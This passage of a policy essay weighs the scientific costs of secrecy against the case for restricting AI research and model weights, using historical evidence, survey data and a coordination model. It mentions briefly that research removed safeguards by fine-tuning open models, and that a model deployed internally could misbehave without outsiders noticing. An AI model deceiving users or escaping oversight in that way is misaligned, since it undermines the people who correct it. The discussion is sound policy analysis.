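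Based on Williams's evidence, a six-month embargo on a risky AI paper might leave the work that builds on it six months behind for good. People who propose embargoes often treat them as nearly harmless because everyone gets the paper in the end. The harm is limited, however, to the results that someone delays.

Williams doesn't conclude that science would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans, and many observers attributed the change to the competition. A closed AI company may likewise both speed up its field and restrict it.

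During the Second World War, the American patent office kept inventions secret on a large scale, which neither DuPont nor Celera did with its discoveries. It ordered more than 11,000 applicants to tell nobody about their inventions, and anyone who disobeyed risked prison. The orders covered about one in 25 patents filed. The office cancelled nearly all of them at once in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months.

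Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later invention. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. This gap came mostly from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross describes a "lost generation" of follow-on work, which resembles the missing year in gene research. Affected companies also moved their patenting into other subjects, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

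Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to inventions by companies inside the research programme. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners, so the ideas may have kept reaching people who could use them. This is some of the best historical support for giving vetted researchers access to a restricted model. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, and Gross can't say how much each advantage mattered.

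The secrecy orders did keep technology hidden. Gross took new technical words from the titles of secret patents and tracked how often they appeared in other patents and in books. Their use jumped in 1945, when the orders ended. Secrecy therefore had a benefit as well as drawbacks, at least while a war was on and the state could jail people for talking.

### Losing touch with the best work

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in Britain and France lost contact with those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late, organisers cancelled conferences, and after the war the Allies boycotted German science. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations to recent enemy work fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists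 had probably not read the newer work, rather than refused to cite it out of patriotism.

American biochemists had relied heavily on papers from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on American research. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on foreign research also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination.

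The losses depended heavily on which papers scientists could no longer read. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists lost the most. If the papers that a few leading AI companies no longer publish would have been among the best, their absence could harm science more than a count of papers suggests, even though universities publish thousands a year.

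The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. The war and boycott disrupted letters, visits and conferences for years, as well as journals. AI researchers still meet, change employers and try out their competitors' products, which spreads unpublished ideas.

### Repeated work, unchecked claims and closed doors

The clearest case of *duplicated effort* is Celera's, since the public project sequenced all of Celera's genes again. In AI, Gokaslan and Cohen rebuilt GPT-2. In quantum computing, Schrottenloher reproduced Google's secret circuits. Some of this work was useful, because a second team can confirm a result and sometimes improve it, as Schrottenloher did. Separated researchers may also work on different things. Iaria and colleagues found that the titles of papers in the two camps became less alike after 1914, so their research seems to have diverged. Secrecy plausibly leads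 to duplicated work, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

*Unverifiable claims* are a more pressing problem for AI, because scientists in many fields now run experiments on models they can't inspect. A psychologist might ask whether a language model solves a puzzle by reasoning or because the answer was in its training data. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that valid conclusions often depend on information available only for open-weight models. Open weights may not be enough for the psychologist, who also needs the training data.

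The company can also change a hosted model after the experiment. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) warns that the model's answers may change without notice, so a second team that follows the published method may get a different result. The rise in reproducible conference papers doesn't solve this, since shared code is little help if the model it relies on is gone. The 2025 paper suggests that anyone who studies a closed model should run the same experiment on at least one open model. That would give later researchers an experiment they could repeat, though it would take some extra work.

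Evidence on *exclusion* comes mainly from the mice, where newcomers made most of the gains once access became cheap. Celera charged universities $7,500 to $15,000 per subscribing laboratory. Whether openness reduces exclusion is less clear in AI. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers using open models avoid per-request fees but often need expensive hardware and technical skill. A small group that needs a model only occasionally may find a hosted one cheaper. Open weights help such a group most when it can run a small model or share a machine with others, or when the hosting company would refuse it an account.

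### What researchers do with open models

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) examined the use of large pretrained models in half a million papers and found that researchers overwhelmingly chose open-weight ones. Availability alone doesn't explain this, since only 48% of the models developers had built were open-weight. Researchers adapted the model to their own purposes 40% of the time when they used an open one, compared with 18% for closed ones. For example, an astronomer can retrain an open image model to sort galaxies without asking for permission.

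This shows what scientists value, but not how much science would be missing without open weights, since some scientists would have paid for a closed model or trained a smaller one. Relying on open models may also have a drawback. The same study found suggestive evidence that papers using larger models had more impact, though this may be because better-funded teams use larger models.

Some research can't be done without a model's weights. The experiments on fine-tuning away safeguards needed them, for example, so some of the evidence about the dangers of open release came from openly released models. A company can do such work on its own closed models, but outsiders have to trust the results it reports.

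Estimates of the economic value are larger but less certain. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan's account of research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Yet they handled only 20% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Nagle and Yue calculated that choosing the best-value model would save users about $25 billion a year. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) describes this as value that organisations forgo. Nagle wrote it for the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in open software.

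Much of that saving would be a transfer from sellers to buyers rather than new wealth. The calculation also assumes that customers who paid more got nothing extra for it, such as reliability or support. Developers seem to have responded to the prices. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that, in a later snapshot, open-weight models handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter traffic that could be classified as open or closed. OpenRouter's customers can switch models in minutes, so the share in the wider economy may be quite different.

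### Open proofs from closed models

Companies that keep their best models private still publish some of what those models find. Anthropic released its attack on HAWK with full working code, although the public could not use the model that found it. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

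In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also read and understood it.

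Keeping the model secret does little to hinder verification of results like these. A mathematician can check a proof and build on it without knowing how it was found, because the evidence is in the proof itself. Lean also needs the whole argument, unlike the program that checked Google's secret circuits, so other people can learn from the proofs it approves. If closed laboratories can train stronger models because they sell access to them, mathematics may well gain more from their published proofs than it loses from their secrecy.

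Few other claims about AI work this way. If a company says that a training method is cheaper, or that a model rarely deceives its users, outsiders would need the model or the data to repeat the experiments behind the claim. Readers also can't tell from published successes how many problems the model failed to solve. And a mathematician with a promising question can't try it on a model that only the company and its chosen partners may use. Geneticists had a similar problem before 1998, when they could read about Cre-lox mice but couldn't easily obtain them.

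### Secrecy as a danger in itself

Some researchers think secrecy makes AI less safe. Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, argue that companies' internal, often private development of AI is a serious threat to society. A company can use a new model for its own research and programming long before outsiders know it exists. During that time, only the company's employees can notice if the model is misbehaving, and their employer wants to keep using it. Safety researchers elsewhere study older models and may prepare for the wrong problems.

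Publishing more papers would not fully answer this concern, because a paper about last year's model reveals nothing about the one the company now runs internally. The usual reply is that companies can let independent evaluators test their models without publishing anything, as happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. The confidential panels proposed for NeurIPS would work in a similar way.

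This reply is convincing for dangerous evidence and unreleased models, but weaker for ordinary scientific mistakes, because a company that chooses its evaluators will get a few people with a fixed task and limited time. For example, nobody appointed Trail of Bits to look for mistakes in the software behind Google's proof.

Evaluators who can't say what they saw also leave the public with a problem of trust, because readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgement instead of the company's. That is an improvement if the evaluators are independent and free to announce that they are dissatisfied, but a much smaller one if the company can end their access when they do. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing their testing methods in full and keeping only the dangerous questions and the model itself confidential.

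### Narrow and broad restrictions

Restrictions vary widely in how much research they affect. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year. Delaying 20 risky ones by three months causes 5 paper-years of delay (20 × 0.25). Delaying all of them by six months causes 5,000, a thousand times as much. The 20 papers may be unusually important, as the evidence from 1914 suggests the best ones are. But even if each mattered 50 times as much as an average paper, the broad rule would still cause about 20 times as much delay, weighted by importance.

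American rules on dangerous pathogens give some idea of how broad restrictions affect research. Laws passed after the attacks of 2001 added many procedures to work on these pathogens and limited who could do it. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared the number of papers per million dollars of funding before and after the laws. The number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. The total number of papers rose, because the government was spending far more.

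It is hard to say how much of this fall the rules caused. A sudden increase in funding pays for new buildings and inexperienced teams, which would lower the number of papers per dollar under any rules. But counting papers also misses some of the harm, because projects that nobody starts produce no papers. Berger (2018) distinguishes the time and money that institutions spend on compliance from indirect harms, such as abandoned projects, missed training and the loss of an institution's ability to do the work at all.

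| Restriction | Likely cost to science | Closest evidence | How well it supports the estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of rare, risky papers | Small, if most papers go through quickly | The NSA's review of cryptography papers | Weakly, because authors could ignore it |
| A delay of a few months for selected results | Follow-on work lags by about the length of the delay | Celera's genes released in 2002 and 2003 | Moderately, though that delay was a year |
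| Omitting a few dangerous details | Small for most readers, larger for anyone repeating the work | No good measurement | Very weakly |
| Publishing the method but restricting the tool | Perhaps 20% to 30% less follow-on work | Engineered mice, Celera's genes | Moderately, because hosted access softens the loss |
| Secrecy for whole areas of research | Several years of missing work, worst near the frontier | Wartime patents, science after 1914 | Moderately on direction, weakly on size |
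| New procedures for everyone in a field | Fewer results for the same money | Pathogen research after 2001 | Weakly, because funding changed too |

No study has compared narrow and broad restrictions within one field, so the order of this table is based on how many results each measure covers and on separate cases from different centuries and sciences. It would be surprising if reviewing a handful of papers hindered science more than closing a whole subject. The order of the middle rows is much less certain. Omitting one detail could hinder science more than a delay if the method depends on that detail. A short delay also uses up more of a result's useful life in AI, where a model may be out of date within months, than in genetics.

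The evidence also covers only how much restrictions hinder research, not how much harm they prevent. A broad restriction might still be justified if it prevented a large enough disaster, and one that barely hinders research is worthless if it prevents nothing. The ranking supports trying the narrow measure before the broad one whenever both would stop the same harm.

Narrow measures can also become broad if nobody has a reason to end them. During the war, American officials could cancel a secrecy order once it was no longer useful, but four agencies had to agree, and it was safer for each of them to do nothing. In the records of the main research agency, Gross found only 311 cancellations among 4,837 orders. In 1951, Congress made each peacetime order lapse after a year unless an agency renewed it. An AI company could similarly set a paper's publication date when it decides to delay it.

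## Who can change the norms, and what stands in the way?

A company can decide on its own when to publish a delayed paper, but a norm requires researchers elsewhere to want it and to expect one another to follow it. Surveys give some idea of what these researchers want.

### What researchers say they want

In autumn 2019, some months after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 they invited, 524 responded, and 59% of those agreed that machine-learning institutions should review research before publication to assess its potential harms. Actual support may be weaker, because agreeing that institutions should review papers is easier than delaying one's own, and people who care about ethics may have been more likely to respond.

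In a much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed nearly 100,000 people with AI papers on arXiv in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents agreed with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The survey didn't define "open-source", so some may have had only the weights in mind and others the code and data too. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%). Two thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts.

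These answers don't contradict the 2019 result, because a researcher can want open models and still want someone to check the riskiest papers. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and some of them may see open models as a remedy. But 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is weaker evidence about the companies that decide whether to release the leading models.

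Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) asked machine-learning researchers how much of the peer review process should be public. Between 85% and 90% supported partly or fully open policies, but only 25% to 40% wanted fully open ones. A 2013 survey offered only fully open or closed, and 80% chose open. Peer review is a different subject from model weights, but the options offered could easily affect surveys about weights in a similar way. People who agree that advanced models should be open-source might choose a staged release or vetted access if a survey offered it.

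Researchers' opinion on the pace of AI seems to have shifted. In a 2023 survey reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, 27% of AI researchers were content with the pace and 15.6% wanted it much faster, three times as many as wanted it much slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Wanting slower development also doesn't imply wanting less publication, since someone might want companies to slow down and to publish more about what they are building.

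### Why agreement is not enough

Researchers who all favour restraint may still publish, because each fears that somebody else will. Suppose a team and some of its rivals have the same risky result. If they all withhold it, the team gains b compared with publishing now. If the team withholds it but any rival publishes, the team loses c, the credit it would have had for being first.

Let p be the chance that every rival withholds, b the team's gain from withholding if they all do, and c its loss from withholding if any rival does not. The team's expected gain from withholding is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 2 and c = 8, the team should expect to gain only if it is more than 80% sure that every rival will withhold. If there are ten rivals and they decide independently, each must be about 98% likely to withhold, because 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.8.

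| Number of independent rivals | How reliable each must be if lost credit costs 8 | How reliable each must be if lost credit costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 98% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99% |

The right-hand column shows the results if somebody protects the team's credit, for example by recording the paper's date, as American physicists did in 1940, or by using a zero-knowledge proof. This protection helps a great deal with one or three rivals. With ten rivals, each must still be 90% reliable, which is a lot to expect of competitors.

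Reducing the number of separate decisions can help more. If all ten rivals follow one committee's advice, they act as a single rival, so the team needs to be only 80% sure of the committee, or 33% sure if the team's credit is protected.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises even when nobody cares about credit. Suppose ten well-meaning teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous result to be safe. If they decide independently, publication effectively depends on the most optimistic team, and there is a 65% chance that at least one team publishes the result.

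The example also favours restraint by assuming that b is positive. A team that publishes while everyone else withholds may get all the credit, and if it values that credit more than the added safety, b is negative. It will then publish even if it trusts the others to withhold, unless someone pays it to wait or penalises it for publishing.

When b is positive, though, the teams lack trust, and public statements can supply some of it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. The statement concerns the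 speed of development, but a similar one could do the same for a publication norm, provided the signatories said what they would withhold and for how long.

### How small a group can shift a convention

A new norm may not need majority support at first. In 2018 Damon Centola and three colleagues published an experiment in *Science* with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, software randomly paired members of a group and showed each pair a picture. The pair earned money if both people typed the same name for it. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name and who made up about 15% to 35% of the group.

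Hardly anyone else switched to the new name until these newcomers made up about a quarter of the group, at which point most of the group adopted it. The change was abrupt, so a campaign could look like a complete failure until shortly before it succeeded.

Participants in the picture-naming experiment didn't care which name won, but a researcher who stops publishing certain results gives up something valuable. The newcomers worked for the experimenters and never wavered, whereas real reformers get tired and change jobs. In Centola's theory, the threshold also varies by setting, so 25% is not a target for AI conferences.

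Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that institutions greatly affect how quickly norms change. Roberta Amato and colleagues traced changes in spelling and vocabulary through two centuries of digitised English and Spanish books. Writers switched abruptly when the Royal Spanish Academy changed a rule, and more gradually when no authority was involved. A conference that puts a question on its submission form is more like the Academy than a group of enthusiasts, so it may also be able to change norms quickly.

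These studies also fit secrecy poorly for a more basic reason. Each researcher who starts reporting their hardware or having risky papers reviewed does some good immediately, even if only a quarter of researchers do so, and others may copy them. But if only a quarter of the teams that have a dangerous result withhold it, the rest still publish it. The evidence on tipping points is therefore much more encouraging for norms about reporting and review than for norms about secrecy.

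### Who can apply pressure

Özcan and colleagues divide the work of governing open-weight models among three groups. Developers and their funders build and pay for the models, experts and safety institutes assess them and set thresholds, and governments regulate. In practice, the employers of leading researchers have the most direct control over publication, because a company can stop a paper and decides whom to promote. It could count a withheld report towards promotion as if it were published, which would lower c in the example above. Few other changes would cost a company so little. Unfortunately, this one would also make staff more comfortable with commercial secrecy.

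Grants give funders little influence over the leading AI companies, but funders could influence universities by providing computing power, because universities often can't afford to train large models. A public computing centre could require a review of a project's risks before allocating time on its machines. That requirement would apply to academic groups that company rules don't cover.

Conferences can get authors to report more, as the NeurIPS checklist did for hardware, but they can't stop authors from posting a result on arXiv. Professional bodies have even less power. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists, asks its members in its 2018 code of ethics to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but an expelled programmer can keep working, unlike a doctor who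 loses a licence.

Websites that host code and models can set conditions for downloads. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, distributes them on Hugging Face behind a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The gate may make a casual misuser hesitate, but the weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone who downloads them can legally upload a copy elsewhere without the gate. A host could demand more for the riskiest models, such as proof of identity or a waiting period. Developers who dislike these conditions can use another host, so the largest hosts would need to adopt similar conditions.

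Researchers can object, refuse or leave. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and the company decided not to renew it. Google also adopted principles that year that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Staff can win concessions while they are united and hard to replace, but they may not be able to defend them later.

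Even one researcher can attract attention by resigning. In September 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere then called for new safety rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Two months later, the Future of Life Institute (2026), in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, criticised the company for pursuing AI that can build better AI. These protests were about what companies develop rather than what they publish. They also work best on people who care what their peers think, and a company can decide that customers and investors matter more.

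Pressure from staff may weaken as AI does more of the research. An AI agent has no career to protect and can't resign and talk to a newspaper. A laboratory that relies on agents needs the goodwill of fewer people, so its written rules become more important. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose formal rules for assigning credit when AI agents take part in science.

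### Organisations that withhold by default

Some organisations have already written such rules. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while it shared more research on safety, policy and standards. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Both policies can also help the companies commercially, because they keep some research from competitors.

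The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI had no product to protect, but it worried that its ideas might help others build dangerous systems sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without checking at each step whether an idea was safe to share.

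Two years later, MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this approach had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The problems were very hard, so secrecy may not have contributed to the failure. Outsiders can't judge whether it did, because they haven't seen the work. For the same reason, other researchers can't learn from the failed attempts and may repeat them. If the ideas were unpromising, the policy probably prevented little harm. MIRI continued to publish some of its other, more theoretical work.

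Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has a more graduated policy. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (November 2025) describes "differential publishing", which means sharing each project as widely as its risks and benefits justify. Every new project starts at the most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify doing so. Apollo also limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, redacts its publications, and weighs the risks of an experiment before running it. It has published no results of the policy, such as how many projects it later shared more widely or how long that took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy works well or holds back useful research.

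*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes the opposite default, under which researchers could withhold dangerous details only after a committee approved the restriction. Any missing part of the required justification would be a reason to refuse. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer independent of the study, and at least one outside subject expert. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, though the more serious tiers of claims would still need a named external reviewer. For the highest tier, the paper proposes a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on people. Members would sign an entry in a public log, while the dangerous content would stay secret.

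The default matters most when people are too busy to discuss a project, because the project then stays secret under Apollo's rule and becomes public under the committee's. Starting from secrecy is sensible for an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities every day, but it would hold back far too much across the whole field, where most papers are harmless. The public log is worth copying under either default, because it would let outsiders count the restrictions and ask why any had lasted so long.

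### Speeding up defence instead

Secrecy fails if one team publishes. *Differential technology development*, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, avoids this problem by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want researchers and funders to speed up work that reduces risk relative to work that increases it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022. The technologies they favour include those that make a risky technology safer, protect people from it, or provide the same benefit more safely.

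In AI, a funder might pay for tools that write and test software patches before funding better tools to find flaws. A university might publish a method for screening DNA orders immediately and delay a paper on designing proteins until companies have installed the screen. The main advantage of these steps is that each helps on its own. A patch protects its users even if ten rival laboratories change nothing, so no one has to be nearly certain that others will cooperate.

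The main objection is that protective and risky work are hard to tell apart. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, hoping to make AI pursue what people want. The method later helped turn language models into assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and their commercial success sped up the whole industry. The method made models both safer and more profitable, and researchers still disagree about whether it reduced risk overall.

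Mistakes like this could be common. Richard Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on many AI safety tests closely track a model's general ability. A company could therefore improve its scores on these tests simply by training a more powerful model. Funders can check for this by asking whether a project improves safety by more than a general gain in ability would.

The objection is stronger for general methods than for specific tools. Repairing a hospital's software, for example, is obviously more protective than writing an attack on it. A funder can start with the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to ordinary scientific judgement. Some secrecy is still needed, because some threats, such as the building-wide master keys, have no quick defence that anyone could speed up.

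### Competition between companies and countries

Competition is the hardest obstacle because it discourages even people who agree that the norms should change from acting. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Several rival chief executives called for restraint in September 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* argued that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

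The same competition pushes companies towards different publication policies. Leading companies protect their methods and sell access to their models, while those that are behind can win users by giving their weights away, as several Chinese developers do. A norm against releasing weights would therefore barely burden the leaders but greatly burden the others, and a norm of publishing training methods would do the reverse. Each company can sincerely support the norm that mainly burdens its rivals. A set of norms that applied to both sides, such as more testing before open releases and more disclosure about closed models, would be easier to defend as fair.

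Leading companies seem to be converging on restricted access. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) points to a *TIME* article that cites Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. Because so few companies are at the frontier, two or three can establish a practice quickly. But they can't easily make a formal agreement, because competition authorities may suspect a cartel when competitors jointly promise to delay products. Even a voluntary pact may therefore need a government's approval.

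President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). American voters seem less worried about this. Among those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Officials' belief that restraint would be one-sided is therefore a bigger obstacle than a lack of public support.

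An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Rules about publication have an advantage over rules about development because everyone can see a violation. If a Chinese or American company posts a model's weights, the other country's government will know within hours, without inspectors. It could not detect a company secretly training the model or sharing it with the army.

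Easy detection does not give anyone a reason to comply. The two governments may still agree on a few things, since neither gains if a terrorist group gets help making a pandemic virus. An agreement covering only knowledge of how to make such a virus would restrict little of either country's industry. An agreement on hacking would be much harder to reach, because both countries' intelligence services use hacking skills themselves.

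*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if countries restricted open weights without doing anything else, users would turn to unofficial copies and less transparent foreign suppliers, and poorer countries would become more dependent on a few companies. It cites the spread of compressed copies of models and the use of hosted services across borders. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, though restriction still hinders casual misusers. The paper recommends combining release norms with testing before release, checks on hardware and oversight by institutions.

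### When a norm needs a law

A norm is enough when each person who follows it does some good and those who ignore it lose their colleagues' respect, as with sharing code or describing the hardware. A law becomes necessary when a single violator could cause severe and permanent harm, stands to gain from the violation, and doesn't care what colleagues think. Publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would meet these conditions, but publishing a cheaper way to train models usually would not.

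In the example of the rival teams, a law gives each team a further reason to withhold. If the government fines a team f for publishing, withholding is worthwhile when p is greater than (c − f)/(b + c). With b = 2 and c = 8, a fine of 5 lowers the required confidence that nobody else will publish from 80% to 30%. A fine of more than 8 makes withholding worthwhile even for a team that is certain somebody else will publish. The law also makes rivals more likely to withhold, since they face the same fine.

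A national law that restricts publication does not bind a rival in another country. If that rival publishes the same result, the team that obeyed the law loses credit for it, and the information becomes public anyway. National law is therefore most useful when the leading developers are in one country or other governments have similar rules. It is least useful when several countries are about to reach the same capability.

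Law also changes slowly, and a vague definition can stop harmless work, as some biologists fear the American pathogen policy of 2026 will. In the United States, the constitutional objection that defeated censorship of cryptography papers in 1978 would probably apply to AI papers too. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which work more like a machine than an argument. This is another reason to leave most papers to norms and reserve law for finished models.

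A law can also damage a norm that its drafters never considered. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) examined how the European Union's main AI law, before its amendment in July 2026, applied to researchers who share models on GitHub. The law exempts open-source AI from some duties, but not high-risk systems or the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. Other general-purpose models get only a partial exemption. A university group that shares its model because a conference expects it to may take on legal duties meant for companies. The uncertainty falls mainly on the people with the least money, because larger companies have lawyers to interpret the rules.

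The same law can make developers disclose more. The Apertus team published a summary of its training data on the European Commission's template and a separate document on transparency and copyright. The team was already committed to openness, so its compliance is weak evidence of the law's power. Stronger evidence would be similar disclosures from companies that have stopped describing their training data. Colleagues' disapproval has not persuaded those companies, but a legal duty could change their behavior because it applies to all their competitors in the European market at once, so none would lose its position by going first.

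Governments could also regulate how companies restrict access. Anthropic and OpenAI now decide which security teams and biologists may use their most capable models, and applicants they reject have no one else to appeal to. A law could require the companies to publish their criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and allow appeals to someone outside the company. Such a law would not need China's agreement or require anyone to release a model.
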